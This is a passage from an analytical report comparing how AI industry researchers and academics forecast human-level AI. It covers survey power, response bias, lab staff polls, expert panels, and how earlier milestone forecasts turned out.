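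Kokotajlo then moved his forecasts much earlier, mainly in response to METR's report on Anthropic. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later when progress looked slow and earlier when it looked fast, which is easier to explain by evidence than by a salary he no longer received.

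In the November update, Lifland and colleagues warn that company employees' reports of their own productivity gains may be too optimistic. But extrapolating from those reports gave mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher, the latest date from any of their methods. Ignoring the reports would therefore have made the overall forecast earlier, although the other methods also relied on information from companies.

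Forecasters who leave a company still face some pressure. The AI Futures Project became known for a scenario set in 2027, so its reputation is tied to that date. Its November update called for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, and an early date makes that call more urgent. Its members may also influence one another. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Eli Lifland's forecast had moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's, which either shared evidence or working together every day could explain. However, the group also published a detailed account of how progress had fallen behind its scenario, which it probably wouldn't have done if it cared only about defending that scenario.

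The public resignations of 2026 provide even less evidence about timing. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February with an open letter warning that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. That same week, the researcher Zoë Hitzig announced in The New York Times that she had left OpenAI, and criticized its introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. Neither gave a date for human-level AI as a reason for leaving, and neither had published an earlier forecast to compare with a later one.

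More such cases would still be misleading, because people who leave quietly don't appear in the news. Suppose 100 researchers leave frontier laboratories. Ninety take ordinary jobs and expect human-level AI three years later than they did before, while ten become public critics and expect it two years earlier. The average forecast moves 2.5 years later, as the pay explanation predicts, but the public hears only from the ten whose forecasts moved earlier. People willing to give up a well-paid job over their beliefs are probably also those whose beliefs depended least on pay.

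Some people who leave also keep their shares, and many keep their friends at the laboratory. A before-and-after survey like the one for people joining companies would work for those leaving if it covered all departing staff and recorded what financial interest they kept.

### Industry and academic experts in energy

Energy researchers have much better data on how a forecaster's employer affects the forecast. Governments use expert estimates of future technology costs to plan research spending, and several teams have pooled these estimates to compare experts from industry, universities and the public sector. If working in an industry generally made people optimistic about its technology, industry experts should predict lower costs than the others.

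The opposite was true for nuclear power. In *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013) combined three surveys from the United States and Europe. After adjusting for other differences, they found that industry experts expected costs in 2030 to be 32% higher than academics did, and public-sector experts 14% higher. Industry experts may have known more about what goes wrong when companies build reactors. They may also have had a financial reason for pessimism, since high expected costs can strengthen the case for public support.

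Cost estimates for solar power did not show this difference. In *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions on experts' estimates of the future costs of photovoltaics*, Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues (2015) studied estimates from 65 experts in five surveys and found that the type of employer had no effect on the experts' central estimates. Working in industry is therefore not enough to predict whether someone will be more optimistic than an academic.

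The comparison with energy experts weakens the assumption that company AI researchers must expect HLMI too soon because their employers would benefit from it, but it has limits. Energy experts estimated the costs of technologies that already existed, and few of them worked for companies whose value depended on a single future breakthrough. Nuclear engineers at an established manufacturer may have more in common with AI researchers at a bank than with those at OpenAI.

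In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence in their judgments about future energy technologies*, Nemet, Anadón and Verdolini (2017) pooled 16 surveys of 169 experts on five energy technologies. Private-sector experts generally expressed more confidence in their estimates than academics and public-sector experts, though the effects of employer varied by technology. By contrast, O'Donovan and colleagues cite sociological work that predicts the people closest to a technology will be the least certain about it.

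Comparing only the 50% dates could miss a difference of this kind in AI forecasts. Two groups could both give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2045, while the more confident group gives it a 2% chance by 2030 and the other gives it 15%. There would be no sector gap in the 50% dates, but the groups would disagree considerably about how urgently a government should prepare.

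## How large a gap the surveys could have missed

Private evidence, selection and pressures at work could explain a gap between industry and academic forecasts, but no survey has clearly measured one. The 2019 regression found no significant difference between academics and others, and the 2023 team did not name employer among the factors associated with forecasts. But "not significant" only means that chance could easily produce a difference that large between groups that agree. A small survey whose respondents disagree widely can miss a large gap.

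### The smallest gap a survey would detect

A survey's power is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Like the 2019 regression, the calculation below uses the natural logarithm of the wait. Let s be the standard deviation of individual forecasts on that scale, and let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of company and university researchers. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages is

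s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

By the usual test, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference. For four in five of them to pass the test, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest difference d that a survey detects with 80% power is therefore

d = 2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

A difference of d means that company researchers' typical wait is shorter than university researchers' by a fraction 1 − e^(−d).

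The 2019 regression implies that s is about 1.2. If 70 company researchers and 220 university researchers gave forecasts, roughly as in the 2019 sample, then d is 0.46, and company researchers' wait would have to be 37% shorter than university researchers' for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 340 company and 1,370 university researchers, about the number who answered the HLMI question in 2023, d falls to 0.20. The survey would then have the same chance of detecting a wait 18% shorter, or about four years less than the 24-year wait.

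Both splits are guesses, and the published numbers imply less statistical power. In 2019, 80% of respondents had a university post, leaving only about 58 of the 289 forecasters as a comparison group. In 2023, Grace and colleagues probably knew the employers of only about 229 people who had given an HLMI forecast. If a fifth of them worked for companies, the team compared 46 people with 183. To give the team an 80% chance of detecting a difference, company researchers would have had to expect HLMI about ten years sooner than the others.

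The 2016 survey could have detected only a very large gap, and its main analysis did not test for one. Grace and colleagues ran a regression on gender, citations, seniority, question framing and region, but left out employer, although they had collected that data.

| Comparison | Company and university researchers | Smallest difference detected with 80% power | In years, on that survey's average wait | Chance of detecting a wait 20% shorter |
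|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, published shares | 54 and 205 | 40% shorter | 18 of 45 | 23% |
| 2019, illustrative split | 70 and 220 | 37% shorter | 15 of 41 | 27% |
| 2019, published share of academics | 58 and 231 | 39% shorter | 16 of 41 | 24% |
| 2023, respondents with known employers | 46 and 183 (split assumed) | 43% shorter | 10 of 24 | 20% |
| 2023, everyone who answered on HLMI | 340 and 1,370 (split assumed) | 18% shorter | 4 of 24 | 87% |

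The last column shows that a moderate gap could easily be missed. If company researchers' forecast wait for human-level AI were 20% shorter than academics', or about five years shorter on the 2023 figures, a check of the 229 people would miss the difference four times in five.

The 2023 survey was much more likely to detect an effect of region than one of employer, because the regional comparison covered 1,609 people, enough to detect a difference of about 16%. The null result for citation count is also uncertain, because the most and least cited quarters contained only 57 and 53 people. The most cited researchers could have forecast a wait a third shorter or longer than the least cited did without the survey reliably detecting the difference.

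One published interval provides a rough check on the 2023 figures. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts of people who received the fixed-probabilities framing, using Yuen's test, which drops the most extreme answers before averaging. The 50% date moved earlier by 12.5 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. Even with about 230 people from 2022 and 875 from 2023, the margin of error was about five years either way. For groups of 46 and 183 with similarly varied forecasts, it would be about 11 years either way.

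The calculation also depends on s. If forecasts in 2023 had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1.2, the smallest detectable difference would be 22% even in the full sample. If one respondent in 100 answered "never", which counts as 100 million years, for the 50% date, s would rise from 1.2 to about 1.9 and the smallest detectable difference in the full sample would be 28%. An analyst comparing sectors would do better to use medians or drop the extremes, as Yuen's test does.

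### Who answered

In the 2023 survey, company researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. This was the largest difference Grace and colleagues found between the two groups. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

The 2019 figures seem to conflict with this, since company jobs were about equally common among respondents and non-respondents. But respondents were more likely to have university jobs, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for citations, region and enrollment in a doctoral program. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), a paper on AI researchers' immigration preferences that uses the same survey, describes this tilt toward academia as a common response bias in surveys of AI talent.

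People with joint posts could explain why the two results differ. At least 15% of the 2019 respondents had both a university and a company post, but the share among non-respondents could have been as low as 4%. People with no university post made up 20% of respondents and 32% of non-respondents, so they were 63% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, close to the 2023 figure for company researchers. About 13% of them replied, compared with 22% of people with a university post. The researchers missing from the 2019 data are therefore mainly those who work only for companies, while professors with a second job at a company may be overrepresented.

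In the 2019 survey, 214 of the 524 respondents did not answer the forecasting questions, perhaps partly because a technical error had left some questions out of part of the survey. Zhang and colleagues published the shares by workplace for all respondents, so the mix could be different among the 289 who gave usable forecasts. Skipped questions were a much smaller problem in 2023, when an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

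### The effect on the pooled date

A shortage of company researchers changes the average forecast by

(company share of everyone invited − company share of respondents) × sector gap

If 15% of the researchers invited respond, and companies employ 15% of respondents and 25% of non-respondents, then companies employ 23.5% of everyone invited. If industry researchers' forecasts are on average five years earlier than academics', the respondents' average is about 0.4 years later than the average for everyone invited.

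An analyst who knew the true shares could correct the average by counting each company respondent as 1.57 people (23.5 divided by 15) and each university respondent as 0.90. This would make the pooled forecast more representative, but it would not change the estimated gap, because everyone within a sector gets the same weight.

### When response distorts the gap itself

The gap is biased only if people's forecasts affect whether they respond, and affect it differently in the two sectors. Suppose half of each sector expects HLMI in 15 years and half in 35. Both sectors then average 25 years, and there is no gap.

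| Who responds | Company respondents' average | University respondents' average | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts don't affect response | 25 years | 25 years | None |
| Late forecasters are 1.5 times as likely to respond, in both sectors | 27 years | 27 years | None |
| Late forecasters are 1.5 times as likely to respond, in companies only | 27 years | 25 years | Company researchers seem 2 years later |

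Because forecasts vary so much, even a weak link between researchers' forecasts and their willingness to respond can have a noticeable effect. Among company researchers, a forecast one standard deviation above the average puts the wait for human-level AI at 3.3 times the average. If each standard deviation makes researchers 10% more likely to respond, the survey will overstate the companies' average wait by 12%, or about three years on a 24-year wait. A larger survey would not reduce this error.

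Testing for this kind of selection requires forecasts from people who did not respond. Müller and Bostrom worried that skeptics would refuse to take part in their survey, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did refuse, replying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They then wrote personally to 28 non-respondents to press them for answers, and only three replied. All three expected HLMI earlier than the mean of their group, while two expected it earlier than the median and one later. These replies don't suggest that most non-respondents were skeptics, but three people are too few to be sure, and those who ignored the personal appeal may differ from those who answered it.

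The 2019 survey provides another test because Zhang and colleagues recontacted people who had given forecasts in 2016. The 49 people whose answers could be matched had given a 50% date of 2062 in 2016, compared with 2058 for the whole 2016 sample. People with later forecasts may have been slightly more likely to reply again, but a four-year difference in such a small group could easily be chance. People with first degrees from Asia, who tended to give much earlier forecasts, also made up a smaller share of those who replied again (14%) than of those who did not (29%). Neither this test nor Müller and Bostrom's compares industry with academia, so the surveys could overstate or understate the gap between them.

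The 2023 team made a better test possible when it tried out its $50 payment. It offered the money to a random 5% of its mailing list and nothing to another 5%, and the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. If the paid group also gave different forecasts, that would suggest the people who reply without payment are not typical. But each group had only about 1,000 people, so too few company researchers would have replied to reveal much about their sector.

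### How regional mix can create or hide a gap

In 2023, people with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than others. If they are more common in companies than in universities, that alone would make company forecasts about 1.1 years earlier for every ten percentage points of difference in their share. Regional mix can also hide a real gap, for example if company researchers expect HLMI two years sooner than university researchers from the same region, but universities have more people with Asian degrees.

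| | Company researchers | University researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait expected by people with Asian degrees | 16 years | 18 years | 2 years |
| Wait expected by everyone else | 27 years | 29 years | 2 years |
| Share with Asian degrees | 27% | 45% | |
| Average wait | 24 years | 24 years | None |

An analyst can correct for this by calculating the gap within each region and averaging those gaps. In the example, this recovers the two-year gap. Correcting the 2023 figures would require the share of people with Asian degrees in each sector, which Grace and colleagues did not publish. Across both sectors combined, 39% of people who gave an HLMI forecast and whose region was known had Asian degrees.

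Regional mix could have had a larger effect in the earlier surveys. In 2016, people with Asian degrees expected HLMI in 30 years and people with North American degrees in 74. If 10% of a sector's respondents had held Asian degrees instead of North American ones, the sector's average would have been about 4.4 years lower. In the 2019 regression, the same change would shorten the typical wait by about 5%, or two years. Adding region and other factors to that regression made the estimated sector gap larger, as would happen if regional mix had been masking part of it.

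People in Asia and company researchers both responded somewhat less often in 2023. If staff at Asian companies were especially unlikely to reply, the company sample would contain too few people with early forecasts. For example, if 40% of the company researchers invited had degrees from Asia but only 30% of those who replied did, the company average would be about 1.1 years too late.

Whether to correct for region depends on the question. Someone asking whether working at a company is associated with earlier forecasts should compare people from the same region. But a ministry that wants to know what the average company researcher expects should leave the regional mix as it is.

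### The gaps that remain possible

The 2019 regression provides the only published margin of error for how timing differs by sector. The combined confidence intervals from its two models run from company researchers expecting a 29% longer wait than university researchers to their expecting a 41% shorter one. If those percentages applied to the 24-year average wait of 2023, and a fifth of respondents worked for companies, company researchers could expect HLMI anywhere from 7 years later to 11 years sooner than university researchers.

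That range assumes that the percentage gap has not changed since 2019 and that the people who replied were typical of their sectors. Selective response as weak as in the example above could move either end of the range by about three years, and correcting for regional mix might move the estimate by another year or two. The 2023 check hardly narrows the range, since it would probably have detected only a gap of ten years or more. These results would be hard to reconcile with a gap of 20 years, but they would fit a gap of five years in either direction or no gap at all.

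The 2023 team could narrow the range without another survey. It did not look up the employers of about 1,500 people who answered the HLMI question. If the team could still match those people's answers to their names, looking up their employers would reduce the margin of error on the gap to about three and a half years either way.

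## Whether frontier laboratory staff differ from other researchers

Frontier laboratories employ only a small share of company researchers, so a survey that pools all company researchers can easily miss a large difference between frontier staff and the rest. Suppose a tenth of company researchers work at frontier laboratories and typically expect HLMI in 6 years, while all other company and university researchers expect it in 24. The average wait for company researchers, calculated on the logarithmic scale of the 2019 regression, would be about 21 years (24 × (6/24)^0.1 = 20.9).

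The table shows how often a survey would detect the difference if individual forecasts varied as much as they did in 2019. It uses the sample sizes assumed earlier for the 2023 ESPAI survey.

| Compared with university researchers | Company and university researchers | Typical company wait | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All company researchers, full sample | 340 and 1,370 | 21 years | About 45% |
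| Laboratory researchers only, full sample | 34 and 1,370 | 6 years | Over 99% |
| All company researchers, known employers | 46 and 183 | 21 years | About 10% |
| Laboratory researchers only, known employers | 5 and 183 | 6 years | About 70% |

Five laboratory researchers analyzed separately would be more likely to reveal the difference than 340 company researchers analyzed together.

A minority of respondents who expect HLMI early affects the date by which a group gives it a 10% chance more than the date by which the group gives it a 50% chance. If everyone's answers follow a gamma curve of shape 2 and analysts average the curves as ESPAI does, the laboratory staff in this example bring the companies' 50% date forward by about 10% and their 10% date forward by about 26%. An analyst who can't identify laboratory staff should therefore compare the sectors' 10% dates as well.

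Since the five main surveys have no separate date for frontier laboratories, the evidence has to come from studies that asked other questions.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to its own staff and to the US public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), published on October 16, reports the results, and a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), describes the method. Employees from all departments, 1,334 in total, answered an internal poll between August 9 and 12. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between August 11 and 23 through an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the adult population.

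One set of questions asked whether AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert by a given year. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents were to consider only what was technically possible, not whether companies would use it. All the staff answered for 2030, while half the public answered for 2030 and half for 2027. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but they differed widely on what it would be able to do by 2030.

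| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

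The treatment of uncertain answers doesn't explain the 52-point difference on Nobel-level discoveries. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysts excluded those answers. Staff couldn't choose "don't know" but could skip a question. Counting every "don't know" as a "no" would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34% and widen the gap.

Public expectations may also be changing quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question. Shifts like this are a reason to compare only surveys taken at about the same time.

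The answers about people's own work are harder to interpret because the two groups do different work. A nurse and a programmer could agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still give very different answers. Anthropic's work was also already unusually automated. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a companion report on employment at the company, according to which Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's repository. The Nobel question is the better comparison because it concerns the same event for everyone.

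Sacher and colleagues also entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model to calculate the growth they implied for the US economy in 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. At 17.1% a year, the economy would double in about four and a half years. These figures are the model's outputs, not forecasts that respondents gave. According to Park, beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference between the two groups.

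Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong among laboratory staff and US workers. They concluded that the groups differed in their experience of AI's capabilities, but probably not in their theories of the labor market. Selection could also explain the results, because people who already expected more from AI may have been more likely to join the laboratories. The survey doesn't show what staff expected before they joined.

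The survey has three serious limits as evidence about the gap between industry and academic researchers. It covers one company, and other laboratories may differ. It includes all departments, so many of the 1,334 may work in sales, law or finance. Its comparison group is the general public, which is a poor proxy for university researchers.

The difference between Anthropic staff and university AI researchers is probably smaller than 52 points, because experts tend to expect faster progress than the public does. A university AI researcher may well expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 but not expect HLMI until decades later, since HLMI requires machines to do every task. The same is true of Anthropic's staff, so their answers can't be used to work out the year by which they give HLMI a 50% chance.

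### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Asking industry and academic experts the same questions at the same time would allow a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has done this since June 2025 in a monthly survey known as LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing.

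LEAP divides its experts into four groups: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The computer scientists are the closest match for academic AI researchers, but only 41 were professors. The others were early-career researchers or held other research posts, some outside universities. Of the 76 industry experts, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, so frontier laboratory staff made up at most about a quarter of the industry group.

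Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the groups were "small and rarely statistically significant". The institute compared every pair of groups on each question where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were significant at the 5% level, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. The institute considered this result similar to what chance would produce.

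That count also gives a rough limit on how much frontier staff could differ. If the 20 frontier employees were one standard deviation more optimistic than everyone else on every question, and the other 56 industry experts were typical, the industry average would rise by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. On any one question, a comparison with the computer scientists would miss a difference of that size almost two times in three. But across all the questions, the same difference would produce nearly 90 significant comparisons, far more than the 32 reported.

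If frontier staff were half a standard deviation more optimistic, the expected number would be about 37, close to what the institute found. On the HLMI question, if forecasts varied as much as they did in 2019, a difference of that size would mean forecasting a wait of about 13 years instead of 24. LEAP is therefore evidence against a very large and consistent difference at frontier laboratories, but it does not rule out one large enough to matter to a government.

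This calculation assumes that all the experts answered every question and that the institute's tests were about as sensitive as a comparison of averages. The same people answered many related questions, so a few unusually optimistic experts could produce a cluster of significant results. Some of the 32 differences may not have involved industry experts, or may have shown them to be less optimistic. LEAP's early questions were mostly about quantities, such as test scores and electricity use, and a person's answers may be only loosely related to when they expect HLMI.

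The panel also surveyed the public. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by then, compared with the public's 10%. If university AI researchers resemble LEAP's experts, comparing Anthropic's staff with the public exaggerates how much the staff differ from academics.

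One of LEAP's best-known results needs careful reading. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance to a "slow" scenario for 2030, in which AI hardly improves, and a 23% chance to a "rapid" one, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

Critics pointed out that experts had forecast how panelists would vote, not the probability of either scenario. The question asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario as the closest match to the world in December 2030. A panelist could choose the closest of the three descriptions even if some of what it described had not happened.

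Suppose one expert thinks there is a 30% chance of spectacular progress, in which case 90% of panelists would choose "rapid", and a 70% chance of slower progress, in which case 5% would. Averaged over the two cases, that expert expects about 30% of panelists to choose "rapid". Another expert is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 30% will choose "rapid". Both would answer 30%, but the second sees no chance that most panelists will choose "rapid". The institute accepted the criticism and rewrote the result as a forecast of panelists' votes.

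The correction affects comparisons with company leaders. Murphy and colleagues contrasted the panel with leaders of frontier laboratories who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Most of the panel expected slower progress, but the 23% figure can't be compared with a leader's probability for human-level AI.

LEAP repeatedly collects forecasts from the same people. If enough panelists move from universities to laboratories, comparing their forecasts before and after the move could eventually test whether people who join laboratories already had different forecasts from other researchers.

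### Interviews about automating AI research

Laboratory and university researchers may differ most over what happens once AI can do AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier laboratories and four had done so before. Nine were academics: three professors, one postdoctoral researcher and five doctoral students. The others worked at other companies or at nonprofits.

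Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which AI builds better AI, which then builds still better AI faster, until the process no longer needs people. Of the 25 interviewees, 17 expected a similar early path, in which AI becomes good at programming and then gradually takes on more of the research itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

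Field and colleagues report an "epistemic divide" in which academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier laboratories. One laboratory researcher defended the word "singularity" because they could not picture the world after such rapid AI self-improvement. The only two interviewees who disliked the term "intelligence explosion" were both academics. The divide was not complete, since one professor expected that people would become the bottleneck in research and that companies would try to remove them from the process.

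This is the most direct evidence that frontier staff and academics think differently about the path to advanced AI, but the groups are tiny. Suppose 8 of the 11 current and former laboratory researchers had considered explosive growth likely, compared with 4 of the 9 academics. If the two groups had the same views, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time.

The recruitment method makes the result harder to generalize. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found seven of their interviewees through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. The academics had therefore probably thought about automated research much more than most professors, so their doubts are unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with the idea. Less interested academics might be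 even more skeptical. But the interviewers also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which could have made the group more divided than the field.

Skepticism about explosive growth doesn't imply a late date for HLMI. A professor might expect steady progress to reach it in 2035, while a laboratory researcher expects little progress until an explosion in 2040. Field and colleagues also found disagreement about timing, but the division they describe between laboratory and university researchers is about explosive growth.

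The gap between what frontier laboratory staff and other researchers can see may widen. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected public release. The most common reason given for keeping models internal was that a released model would also help competitors. A start-up founder disagreed, arguing that laboratories have to show investors growing revenue and that holding back a model is expensive.

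### Opinions about scaling and slowing down

Larger surveys of AI researchers have covered related subjects, but their pooled results show little about frontier staff. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI, and about 157 of the 475 participants worked outside academia. If a tenth of those 157, about 16 people, worked at frontier laboratories, reversing all their answers would change the 76% figure by only about three percentage points.

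*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a more recent survey, in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Like answers about risk, this preference doesn't show when a researcher expects HLMI, since someone who expects it in 2070 may still object to how companies are using today's systems.

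Many frontier laboratory employees have also publicly expressed concern about the pace of progress. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. According to the statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. In a comment published with the statement, Shengjia Zhao wrote that frontier laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

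The number of signatures makes it unlikely that only a few executives take rapid progress seriously. But it doesn't show what the typical employee forecasts, because people chose whether to sign. Some who expected HLMI soon may have refused because they opposed government involvement or worried about their careers. Others may have signed as a precaution while thinking rapid acceleration was unlikely. The statement described what the companies believed and called the resulting acceleration hard to predict, so signing it did not commit anyone to a date.

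### What an internal poll could establish

Anthropic has shown that a laboratory can poll its staff and publish the results. A poll designed to compare laboratory staff with university researchers would use the HLMI question from ESPAI, keep its definition, and randomly assign respondents to one of its two framings. A survey organization would ask university researchers the same question in the same month. With 200 researchers from laboratories and 200 from universities, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if one group's forecast wait were about 28% shorter than the other's, or roughly seven years on a 24-year forecast.

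Anthropic's results would be much more useful if the company reported research staff separately from sales staff and others who have no contact with model training. Its sample already includes all departments, so it could publish this breakdown for the answers on Nobel-level discoveries. A large difference between departments would suggest that technical evidence influences researchers' forecasts, though researchers might also have joined with different expectations.

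Comparing staff by length of service would also help explain why their forecasts differ from those of university researchers. Someone in their first week at a laboratory has had little time to learn from unreleased models or absorb colleagues' opinions. If newcomers gave the same early dates as staff with three years' experience, selection would probably account for much of the difference. If newcomers gave dates close to the university forecast and longer-serving staff gave earlier ones, the job would be a more likely cause. But the laboratory might also have changed the kind of person it hired, so following the same newcomers for a year would provide stronger evidence than comparing them with longer-serving colleagues.

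Staff may hesitate to contradict their employer in a poll it runs. An outside organization could collect the answers, keep individual responses from the company and agree with it in advance on which breakdowns to publish. That agreement would prevent a laboratory from releasing only the results that helped it attract investors or avoid regulation. Publishing a median forecast date would reveal far less about unreleased models than publishing test scores, although a sudden change in research staff's forecasts could still alert competitors to an important development.

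## Whose capability forecasts have come closer

Nobody can score a forecast of HLMI by 2045 until HLMI arrives or 2045 passes. Analysts can score forecasts of narrower achievements, such as folding laundry or winning at poker, much sooner. If company researchers know something that university researchers don't, their forecasts of these milestones should be more accurate.

### The milestone questions

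In 2016, the ESPAI team asked about 32 tasks and got at least 24 answers on each. The team asked about the same tasks in 2022, then added seven for 2023. Each respondent in 2023 was asked about four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 answers. In all three rounds, the team asked when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

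In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about 22 milestones, 18 of them from the 2016 list. Each respondent was asked about three, which gave about 36 forecasts per milestone. Respondents forecast when someone would have achieved the milestone and made the achievement public, which is easier to check than feasibility.

None of these teams' papers includes milestone forecasts by sector. The 2023 responses are public, but an outside analyst would again need the employer codes for the 369 people whom Grace and colleagues looked up. Those people supplied only about 33 of the 250 answers on a typical task. If a fifth of those 33 answers came from company researchers, the analyst would be comparing about 7 company researchers with 26 academics. If the forecasts varied as much as those for HLMI in 2019, company researchers would have to predict a wait about 76% shorter than academics did for the analyst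 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Combining all 39 tasks would give about 1,300 answers, about 260 of them from company researchers, which might be enough to see whether one sector's forecasts were generally closer.

### How the pooled forecasts turned out

Levermore (2023) compared the 2016 forecasts with events up to February 2023. He estimated that respondents had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and judged that ten had happened. AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

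The table compares six pooled forecasts with what happened. The 2016 dates come from the averages that Grace and colleagues published, and the 2023 date comes from their preprint.

| Task, in the survey's terms | Survey | 50% date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | Early 2020 | A program beat top players in July 2019 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games, with no game-specific knowledge | 2016 | Early 2025 | Met in March 2020, according to Zhang and colleagues; not met by February 2023, according to Levermore |
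| Write concise, readable Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | Mid-2024 | Met by February 2023 |
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players | 2016 | Mid-2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 2016 | Early 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics without more human input | 2023 | 2050 | Researchers proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026 |

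By far the largest error in the table is in mathematics. The survey question listed the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, as examples of long-standing open problems. The Riemann proof came three years after the survey, while the pooled forecast had given a 50% chance of success within 27 years. The question requires the AI to work without further human input once it has a list of problems, so a proof that people guided would not strictly count. But even if an unaided solution took another five years, it would come almost two decades before the forecast date.

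Respondents in 2023 also gave AI a 50% chance of proving publishable theorems by 2045. AI has solved other famous open problems since then, so this date looks much too late too. To meet the survey's definition, though, AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish, and it must come up with the theorems itself. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so proving it doesn't show that AI can decide which theorems are worth proving.

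The games and robotics forecasts, by contrast, were too early. Respondents expected AI to master the video game Angry Birds within three years, but it had not done so after more than six. Later respondents also seem to have thought many of the 2016 dates were too early. For 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, the newer forecasts were later, even though the forecast date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier by 2023.

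Missed dates are harder to interpret than early successes, because a task can be feasible before anyone demonstrates it publicly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Angry Birds may have been feasible for years without any large company trying, since academic teams with less computing power have won most of the competitions. The competition's organizers thought instead that deep learning was poorly suited to the game. Under ESPAI's wording, a forecaster who expected the task to be feasible by 2019 could still claim to be right.

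Judges can also disagree about whether a milestone has been met. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as met because DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark, but Levermore did not. In the strategy game StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of players on the European server, but this fell short of beating the very best players, as the question required. An analyst who compares sectors should therefore decide which milestones were met before looking at who forecast what.

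How close a forecast comes also depends on how analysts pool the answers. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 Atari forecast using median parameters and got late 2033 instead of early 2025. That made the forecast almost 14 years too late, rather than five, when measured against Agent57's result.

### Scoring an early surprise

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score. For one event, it is

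(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

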